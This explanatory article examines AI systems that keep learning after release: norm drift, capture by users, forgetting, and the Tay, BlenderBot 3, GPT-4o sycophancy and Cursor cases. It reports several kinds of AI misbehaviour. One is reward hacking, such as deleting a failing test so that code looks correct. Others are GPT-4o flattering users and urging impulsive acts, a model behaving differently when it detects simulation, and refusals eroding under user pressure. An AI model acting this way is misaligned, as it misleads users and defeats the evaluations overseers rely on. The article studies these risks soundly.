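# AI systems that keep learning after release: norm drift, capture by users and the role of fixed versions

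## Fixed releases and learning during use

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Most reach the public as fixed releases. A developer trains a network, stops the training, tests the result, gives it a name and a number, and serves that same network to everyone until a successor replaces it. In learning during deployment, also called continual, continuous or online learning, the developer keeps updating the network from its use while it serves users.

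Whether a model is fixed or keeps learning can affect its norms, meaning what it treats as acceptable. These norms include which requests it refuses, how much it flatters users and what language it will repeat. Developers instill norms through training, and further training can remove them. If the new training material comes from users, the norms may drift without anyone choosing the change, or a few persistent users may end up setting them for everyone. The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its launch in 2016.

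### Training, freezing and testing

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly activity in one artificial neuron affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps called weight updates. In each update, a program gives the model a batch of text, computes a score for its errors (the loss), and works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in that direction: new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w), where η is the step size.

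In the first stage, pre-training, the loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word given 0.9 adds 0.11. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two later stages. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions from worked examples, and alignment adjusts it towards answers that people prefer, which includes declining harmful requests. All the stages change the same weights, and refusals are not stored separately, so any later update that changes the model's skills can also change its behaviour, including its refusals.

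The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. A fixed release is a checkpoint that the developer chooses and then leaves unchanged. Testing depends on the freeze. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, it tests the same model that people will use, so its findings hold until the next version.

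Fixed releases still let users influence later versions, though with a delay of months. Companies collect feedback, train a new version partly on it, and test that version before releasing it, so what people do with a model this spring may well shape the one they get in autumn. Outsiders largely have to trust that a released version stays fixed, since developers publish little about how often they change the model behind a given name.

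### What can change after release

A model with frozen weights can still behave differently from one day to the next, because its answers also depend on the context, which holds the current conversation and any documents the user has added. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a context of about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn* on the news site Transformer. Models adapt quite well within the context. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) how he writes essays with a model paragraph by paragraph. The model's first suggestions are bad, but they improve after he rewrites one himself, and that improvement is lost when the session ends.

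Persistent memory carries information from one session to the next. The software saves text or other records and puts them back into the context later, so a chatbot that recalls a user's name has looked it up. Agents that keep notes on their own work use saved records much more extensively, also without any change to the model's weights.

Only a weight update changes the network itself. In principle, one can detect such a change by clearing the conversation, deleting every stored record and asking again. If the behaviour still differs from what it was at release, the weights have changed. Someone who finds a harmful note in a memory store can delete it, but, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, no one yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The practical remedy is rollback, which replaces the faulty version with an earlier saved one and loses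 whatever else the system had learned since.

Weight updates also differ in whom they reach. A developer can update the single set of weights that serves everyone, or limit an update to one person or firm. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for private updates. It leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which by Transformer's comparison needs about as much memory as a short phone video. Google lets business customers tune Gemini models this way. Trajectory, a startup of 18 people, offers more continuous training. Its customers connect a freely downloadable model to their own work software, and the platform retrains the model on the results, as Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. Its clients include Harvey, whose product analyses contracts. Corrections made at one client need not change anyone else's model.

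A shared update, unlike a private one, lets one person's input alter the model that a stranger uses. Shared updates also hold most of the commercial value. Patel argues that learning on the job would be enormously valuable because copies of a model could merge what they learn from all their jobs, while human workers learn one job each. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes a halfway design from Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, in which specialised agents would learn on separate jobs and a central model would then absorb their lessons in batches. The learning would begin as private but become shared once the central model absorbed it, and users would then be exposed to other people's input as with any shared update.

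### The scale of update cycles

The update cycle is the time from collecting user data to serving the weights trained on it. Fixed releases have a slow cycle, with a new version every few months. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, developers fine-tune their models further every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a hypothetical AI worker whose weights change each night. The code editor Cursor has already updated a model of its own about every five hours. At the fastest extreme, the weights would change after every exchange.

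A developer who releases four versions a year decides four times whether a model is fit to release. Updating the model every five hours would require about 1,750 such decisions a year. The developer could still require each version to pass a test before it reaches users, but the test would have to be automatic and finish within hours, which rules out weeks of probing by outside experts. If the model changes after each exchange, there is no time for such a test, and the developer can only monitor the running system and roll it back when something looks wrong.

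A model updated every hour with a tiny step size may change less over a year than one thoroughly retrained once. But such a short cycle leaves people little time to examine the model between updates, and it removes the clear boundary between one version and the next.

### Forgetting and its remedies

Developers have had a strong technical reason to avoid frequent updates during use. Training a network on something new can sharply reduce its performance on what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in today's large ones.

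A model with a single weight w shows how training on a new task can damage an old skill. Let its error be (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task brings w to 1. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 3. This reduces the new error to zero but raises the old error from 0 to 4, because the second round of training minimizes only the new error.

Replay, the most direct remedy, mixes old training data in with the new. With equal parts of each, w settles at 2 and each task has an error of 1. Another approach adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before. With a penalty of 3 × (w − 1)², w settles at 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 on the old task and 2.25 on the new one. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2017. It estimates how important each weight was to earlier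 tasks and penalises changes to the most important ones most heavily. Developers can also add new parts to the network. In this example, w stays at 1 and a second number, 2, is added to it for the new task only. Both errors are then zero, provided that something can identify the current task. Real networks have billions of weights, and training can often find settings that suit both tasks, so the trade-off is usually milder than in this example.

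Each remedy has drawbacks. Replay needs storage, and Chen and colleagues note that keeping old samples raises a privacy problem, which would be acute if the samples were users' conversations. Penalties need little storage but restrain new learning. Added parts protect old skills best but make it harder for one task to benefit from another. The stability–plasticity dilemma, as researchers have called it since the 1980s, underlies all of these drawbacks. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* summarizes it as the need for a system to change enough to learn but not so much that it forgets.

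Replay and penalties are both anchors, meaning methods that pull an updated model back towards a fixed reference. An anchor preserves only what its designer thought to include. If the replayed data contain programming problems but no refusals, the model may keep its programming skill and lose its refusals, and a test of programming skill would not detect the loss. An anchor can also preserve too much. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) questions the field's usual assumption that a lifelong learner should retain everything, as if it had trained on all its tasks together. This matters for norms because a developer will want some to survive every update and will want to correct others, and a method that protects whatever the model learned first will also protect the errors.

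Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, tries to get around the dilemma by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. An ordinary language model in effect has two speeds: its attention mechanism responds to each new word but keeps nothing after the conversation, while its weights keep what they learned in training and don't change after release. In Nested Learning, fast components handle the immediate context, slower ones pick up more stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay nearly fixed. Google's prototype, Hope, builds on an earlier design, Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights when the input is surprising while the main model stays frozen.

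Hope predicted text better than a standard model of the same general type and several rivals, and it was good at finding single facts buried in long documents. Google's researchers also had a model learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary learning from context, the model lost the first language as it learned the second, but with three memory speeds it did nearly as well as when it learned only one. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thinks the results still leave forgetting unsolved, and he raises a separate objection about trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." The published tests measure knowledge and recall, but not whether a model built like this would keep refusing what its developer had taught it to refuse. The design also does not determine who shares an update, because a service can discard fast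 weights after each session or keep them for one customer, and those updates then never reach anybody else.

### Forecasts, and the position in December 2026

Patel started much of the recent argument in June 2025, when he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures, and that written notes are a poor substitute. He compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing the next pupil a page of instructions. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any white-collar work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that November that the gap is a major obstacle.

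Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful, saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. A co-author of *AI 2027*, replying to Patel's post, gave a 50% chance that it would be solved by the end of 2028, arguing that automated research would speed up the invention of continual learning methods.

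Some of this disagreement is about whether the weights need to change at all. A February 2026 conversation with Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast included a section titled "Is continual learning necessary?" Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that many useful tasks are limited by something other than learning on the job, and that ordinary reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) could do more of what people do if models judged their own work better and needed fewer examples. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. The essay *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and better use of long contexts will make a simple form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. If these views are right, a laboratory could meet most of the commercial demand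 while keeping the weights fixed.

In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel granted the force of that argument but did not accept it. He argued that a context that grows with every user's experience will not scale, so the lessons have to go back into the weights. He also complained that laboratories use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users and learn almost nothing from it. That complaint would make little sense if laboratories were already training the leading models on live use. In August Pathways AI said that continual learning still happened entirely through text files and the software around the model. In September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036, and one of the reasons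 Millidge gave was that continual learning might prove too hard to solve.

Little changed in the last weeks of the year. OpenAI released its newest general models in November as numbered versions with a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was still comparing GPT 6.2 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5 as two distinct products in *AI #197*. A preprint of 16 November drew attention because a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the experiment used practice problems and involved no users.

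On the public evidence, Douglas's prediction has not come true for general models, with less than a month of 2026 left. No leading laboratory has announced that it updates such a model's weights from live use. This conclusion is tentative because "satisfying" has no agreed test and companies do not disclose everything they run. The prediction looks more accurate for narrow work. Baseten (2026), a company that serves and trains models for businesses, considers continual learning "essentially solved" for tasks with a fixed form and a well-defined output, such as sorting documents. Baseten has a commercial interest in this claim, but Trajectory's customers suggest that there is a real market for such systems.

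### Norm drift and capture by users

Norm drift is a gradual change, which nobody decided on, in what a model treats as acceptable. The Oxford essay illustrates it with an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights according to what satisfies users. CodeBot declines to explain how to break into a system. The user replies that he is a security professional testing his own network, a claim that is usually true, and he is pleased when CodeBot gives way. Over thousands of such exchanges, the model refuses less and less. An attacker who tells the same story is just as pleased with the answer as an honest user, so user satisfaction provides no way to distinguish them, and no training signal pushes the model back toward refusing.

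If CodeBot's developer had looked at the evidence and chosen to relax the rule, that would be a policy decision rather than drift, even if the decision was bad. Reward hacking is also different from drift. In reward hacking, the model gets a high training score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, for instance by deleting a failing test so that the user sees no errors and accepts the code. This can happen in a single round of training on a fixed set of tasks, with no users involved. Learning from use creates more opportunities for reward hacking because a user's click of approval is a loose measure of good work.

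Capture by users means that a group gains more influence over a shared model than its size or the developer's intentions warrant. Suppose a model has 1,000 users and learns from their ratings, each counting equally. Twenty enthusiasts rate 50 answers a day, and the other 980 users rate one answer a week. In a week the enthusiasts supply 7,000 ratings and everyone else 980, so 2 per cent of the users provide 88 per cent of the ratings. The enthusiasts need not be hostile or even know of each other. If the developer had picked them as expert reviewers, their influence would be intended and this would not be capture. If each user had a private adapter, the enthusiasts would change only their own copies of the model.

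Transformer predicts that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training over time. The first prediction has some precedent, because companies have released chatbots that learned from the public. The second is a guess about systems that no leading laboratory is known to run.

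## Tay and two later public failures

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It designed Tay to imitate a flippant 19-year-old American and entertain people aged 18 to 24. Tay's developers built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Microsoft advertised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

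Tay soon had more than 50,000 Twitter followers and sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). It was online for about 16 hours and averaged roughly 100 tweets a minute. It denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and took Tay offline.

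### Copied tweets and unprompted ones

Much of Tay's worst material came from users telling it "repeat after me", a command that made it post whatever words came next. Walker (2016), writing for the magazine Reason, called this "a poorly conceived piece of programming". Posters on the message board 4chan had been baiting Tay since the morning of the launch. Late that afternoon a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and about five minutes later someone had posted instructions for it on 4chan. Repeating a sentence on request requires no learning, so a model with frozen weights could do it. A screenshot that left out the user's request would make the copied words look like Tay's own.

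The command does not account for all of Tay's offensive replies. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes a user who, during an unremarkable conversation, asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up". A writer for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a crude remark about Swift and rape.

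These replies look like things Tay learned from users that day, and they may be. Tay could have updated its weights from the conversations, or stored users' messages and drawn on them for later replies, which would be a form of persistent memory. But the day's users may have had no influence on the replies. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued in *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay* that the bot was parroting its old training text and performed badly from the start. The commenter had no inside knowledge, but the Gervais reply fits this explanation quite well. It reads like a stock sentence with names inserted, and Tay could have assembled it on its first morning if Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism appeared close together in its original data.

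Tay's contradictions also leave the question open. The Verge found that within about 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now". It praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero in one tweet and mocked her in another, and no user had dictated either tweet. These contradictions are hard to explain if hostile users had steadily pushed the model in one direction. They would fit a model that went along with whoever was talking to it, but also one that drew at random on a mix of internet text.

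One way to help distinguish these explanations would have been to ask Tay the same questions from a new account at launch and from another new account that evening. Neither The Verge nor MIT Technology Review reports such a comparison or traces a phrase from one user's message to a later reply to somebody else. Deletions and apparent editing also made the record harder to interpret. Tay gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, and almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online campaign that had targeted women in the games industry. Reporters suspected that Microsoft's staff had written those replies. If so, some of the norms that Tay showed in public were rules its developers had added by hand, and are not evidence of what it had learned.

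### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's early statements left it unclear whether learning had caused Tay's inappropriate responses. One, which The Verge printed, began "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which implies that Tay's conversations had changed it. In another, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which could mean that users exploited the repeat command without Tay learning anything.

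Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. He said a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had then exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He took full responsibility for failing to foresee it, but did not identify the vulnerability or explain how Tay used people's messages.

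Microsoft never published the mechanism, so it is unproven that Tay's weights changed during those 16 hours. The advertised learning may also have been narrower than people assumed. Tay's website promised an experience "more personalized for you", and on launch day one of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay made it smarter about how it could speak "to you". If Tay adapted to each user separately, as a private adapter would today, the people baiting it would have changed only their own conversations.

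The closest thing to an official answer is a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE released four years later, in October 2020, with contributions from 11 other organisations. Microsoft introduced it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue. The catalogue's case studies classify Tay under "poisoning", meaning the corruption of a model through its training data, and state that the bot used its Twitter conversations as training data to improve. This is evidence that Tay learned in some way, but it doesn't establish whether any training took place before Microsoft shut the bot down, or whether the training changed weights or only added to a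 stock of phrases.

Later writers have mostly treated it as settled that Tay learned from its users. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* describes Tay as a system that added its chats to its training data. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, class it as "learning software", which they define as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue that anyone who exposes such software to the public takes on an extra burden of care. Much of that argument would hold even if Tay had learned nothing, because Microsoft had released a bot that posted strangers' words under the company's name.

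Tay is good evidence of how users treat a public chatbot. Within hours of its launch, with no pay and little planning, people probed it for weaknesses and told one another what they found. A developer who updates a shared model from public conversations should expect users to do the same. Tay's 16 hours online are not enough to establish how far those users could have changed the model's weights.

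### Xiaoice and Zo

Microsoft released Xiaoice, an earlier chatbot, in China in 2014, and Lee put its audience at "some 40 million people". Santa Clara University's *A tale of two chatbots* cites a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with it every day, often after heartbreak or the loss of a job, and often told it "I love you". By the time Tay launched, Xiaoice had been running for well over a year without a comparable scandal. Lee wrote that this success led Microsoft to wonder whether a similar bot would charm people in "a radically different cultural environment".

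Xiaoice's record is evidence against the idea that any chatbot that talks to millions of strangers must soon turn vile, but it is much less useful for explaining why Tay did. The two bots differed in language, country and audience. Many of Xiaoice's users talked to it privately for comfort, while Tay's users had a reason to seek shocking replies because they could show them publicly on Twitter. China's internet is also heavily censored, so fewer people may have tried to provoke Xiaoice in public, and fewer of the offensive replies they got may have spread. Lee also did not explain whether Xiaoice updated anything from its users. If its weights stayed fixed, its good record is not evidence about learning during deployment.

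Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing on 30 March 2016. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling people "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Microsoft took it down again and never relaunched it. In December 2016 the company released a successor, Zo. Tay's failure is even harder to interpret because Microsoft never released a repaired version to the same public to show which repair mattered.

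### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The chatbot could search the web and kept a persistent memory of details about the person it was talking to. Its largest version had 175 billion weights. Unlike Microsoft, Meta published how its chatbot worked, in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training data, the safety filters and the plan for learning from the public.

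The plan depended on feedback buttons that let users give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which might prompt the user to write a correction. Meta kept the conversation for research unless the user unticked a box. It intended to remove identifying details, release the data to other researchers and train later versions on it.

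Shuster and colleagues wrote that BlenderBot 3 "continually" learns, but explained in a footnote that training would happen in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". It was therefore a fixed release with a long update cycle.

Over its first weekend, the bot repeated antisemitic stereotypes and claimed that Donald Trump was still president. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had posted screenshots of both. In one, the bot described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". It also told people that it was a Christian. Hearing wrote that the bot "learns from conversations it has", which was a fair paraphrase of Meta's publicity. Readers who remembered Tay would naturally have blamed the users again.

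In this case users cannot have caused the failure by retraining the model, because no retraining had taken place. What the bot said that weekend came from its launch weights, the web pages it looked up, its notes and the current conversation. Its pre-training text included a large collection of Reddit discussions. Shuster and colleagues also found that the bot tended to copy directly from search results, which caused errors when a page was out of date. An old page may explain the claim about Trump. If Meta had published as little as Microsoft did, people would probably remember BlenderBot 3 as a second chatbot that the public had corrupted.

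Meta had warned from the start that the bot could make "rude or offensive comments", as Fortune (2022) pointed out. After the weekend Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, added a note to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies "painful" but defended public demonstrations as necessary. She reported that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations and that a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages. Users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the replies as inappropriate (about 290 messages), 1.36 per cent as nonsensical and 1 per cent as off topic. An earlier count by Shuster and colleagues put the share flagged as rude or inappropriate at 0.16 per cent for the largest version and 0.04 per cent for a much smaller one, but these rates are based on only about 15 and 6 flagged messages.

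User flags are a poor measure of how often a chatbot gives offence, because someone who has deliberately coaxed a slur out of it may well not flag the reply. Meta later had paid raters judge the conversations, and they found higher rates. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, by Xu, Ju and colleagues, reports inappropriate replies 0.6 per cent of the time in ordinary conversations and up to 2.4 per cent of the time when the user was hostile or abusive. The second figure is about 20 times the rate in Pineau's note, but the two counts cover different periods and used different judges, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the users' flags missed.

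The users' messages were much ruder than the bot's. In an early sample, paid raters judged 31 per cent of users' messages to be bad and classed 42 per cent of those as rude or inappropriate, which is about 13 per cent of all user messages. In the same exercise, raters put none of the bad replies from the smaller version of the bot in that category. Xu and colleagues classed about 30 per cent of participants as adversarial or toxic. If Meta had trained the bot every night to imitate its users, the bot would have had many bad examples to copy.

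Because Meta worked in batches, it had time to sort the material first, and its researchers were already developing methods for filtering out hostile users. Meta later collected more than 353,000 conversations from people who chose to share them, and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. It used these to train an updated model, BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of the new model's replies as good, against 85.3 per cent for the original, and Xu and colleagues also found it safer in difficult conversations. The training data came from the same public that had produced the embarrassing weekend, although paid raters had helped to sort the good replies from the bad.

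### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update, not trolls, made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had already released five major updates to it since May 2024, all under the same name. It began rolling out the sycophantic one on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company worried about the effect on people who relied on the model emotionally or came to it with mental health problems.

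OpenAI adjusts its models with reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

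An example with invented numbers shows how adding a sensible signal can do this. In this example, a user proposes a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the candid answer. If each signal counts for half, the candid answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery, as it does whenever approval makes up more than three-sevenths of the total. This can happen without anyone deciding that the model should flatter, and even if users click honestly on the answers they enjoyed.

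Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked fine. So did the A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of people on the old one. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

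The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on those same clicks. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering. Only the expert testers applied a different kind of judgement, and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

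Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second, published on 2 May, and likened it to a good engineering report on a system outage (Willison, 2025).

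The affected version was a fixed release, but user feedback had shifted its norms because OpenAI had used earlier clicks in a single round of training. Updating a model less often therefore doesn't remove the danger of a bad training signal. It did make this case easier to repair, because OpenAI had one recent update to suspect and a saved version from before it. If OpenAI had been updating the model every five hours, it would have released about a dozen more versions between Friday and late Sunday, each trained partly on people's reactions to the previous version's flattery.

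The episode only partly fits the idea of norm drift. Nobody at OpenAI chose to make the model sycophantic, but the change came in a single step rather than gradually. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, it was not capture by users either, since the company did not describe a small group steering the model. Millions of people clicking on answers they liked would be enough to cause the change.

The thumbs signal probably contributed, but this has not been proven. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was only that each change might have played a part once all of them were combined. Isolating the signal's effect would have required training two models that differed only in that signal, and neither post reports such a comparison. OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce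 even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected hardly anyone to notice.

### Limits of the public record

Nobody has published how many of Tay's 96,000 tweets were offensive, or what share of GPT-4o's answers that weekend were sycophantic. If 1,000 of Tay's tweets were offensive, the rate would be about 1 per cent, but the public formed its view from a few dozen. Only BlenderBot 3 has published rates, and those depend heavily on who did the judging. It is also the only one outsiders can examine properly, because Meta released the conversations that users agreed to share and gave researchers access to the weights. Nobody outside Microsoft can rerun Tay's launch day to see what a different filter, or no learning at all, would have changed.

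The press is also more likely to cover failures. If five of 100 chatbots that learn from the public fail badly, and the press covers those five and only one of the other 95, readers will see a failure rate of five in six when the true rate is one in twenty. Xiaoice's uneventful record became widely known in the West largely because Tay had failed and Microsoft wanted to mention a success. Other companies may have updated chatbots from their users for years without trouble, and they would have had little reason to write about it.

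A system with no public failures may still have problems, though. All three of these failures showed within days, and people could compare the offending replies with what they expected of a chatbot. A model that gave in to its users a little more each week might never produce a reply that caused a scandal. Its users would get used to the change, and unless someone had saved its answers from the year before, nobody would have anything to compare the new ones with.

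## Products retrained from use within hours

The maker of Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, has given the clearest published account of a language model that learns from its users while it serves them. It used this method, with updates shared across users, to train two of its own models. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that follows written instructions by reading files, running commands and changing code.

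### Tab

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Bad suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor's engineers wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject.

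They used a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The model varies its actions at random, a program gives each action a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. In a simplified version, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

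0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is above zero only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises this reward will show only suggestions that are at least that likely to be accepted. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. The model learns from users' reactions how likely acceptance is, but the developer decides how many unwanted interruptions a useful suggestion is worth. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated and also took account of the suggestion's size.

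Cursor sent each new checkpoint to users, collected their reactions and trained again in a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. The cycle was short because policy gradient updates need fresh data. Each update multiplies the reward for each action by the direction that would make that action more likely, then averages the results. The average is correct only if the actions came from the current model. After an update, the reactions already collected were responses to an older model, and the new one would have made different suggestions.

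The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70.

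Acceptance is a limited measure of quality because it shows only that the code looked right to the user at the time, so a plausible suggestion with a hidden bug gets the same reward as a correct one.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor released the first named version of Composer on 29 October 2025, as Willison noted that day. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company had begun to train it on live use as well. Until then, Composer had learned mainly in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well, but not the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, mentioned the further problem that the model could sometimes tell a simulated environment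 from a real one and behaved differently in the simulated one.

In each cycle, software in the editor first records how people respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards. Cassano said the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced, but he would not describe the reward in detail. Most tasks are short, so the reaction usually comes within an hour. A training program then calculates and applies changes to all the model's weights.

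Cursor next runs the new checkpoint through automatic tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench. If the checkpoint does not perform significantly worse, Cursor serves it through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user. The whole process takes about five hours.

The tests can block an update, but tests that stop only significant losses may let small ones add up over many cycles. Jackson and colleagues mention no test of refusals or other norms. A benchmark can also become less reliable by accident. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it had unintentionally trained a later model on an old copy of its own code, which gave that model an advantage on CursorBench.

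A model must already be good before it can learn from live use because, as Cassano pointed out, people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. In a simulation, developers can have a model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a live task gives them only one attempt, and a real person suffers if it goes wrong. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, described live training as the "cherry on top". The updates every five hours adjusted a model that had acquired most of its habits earlier.

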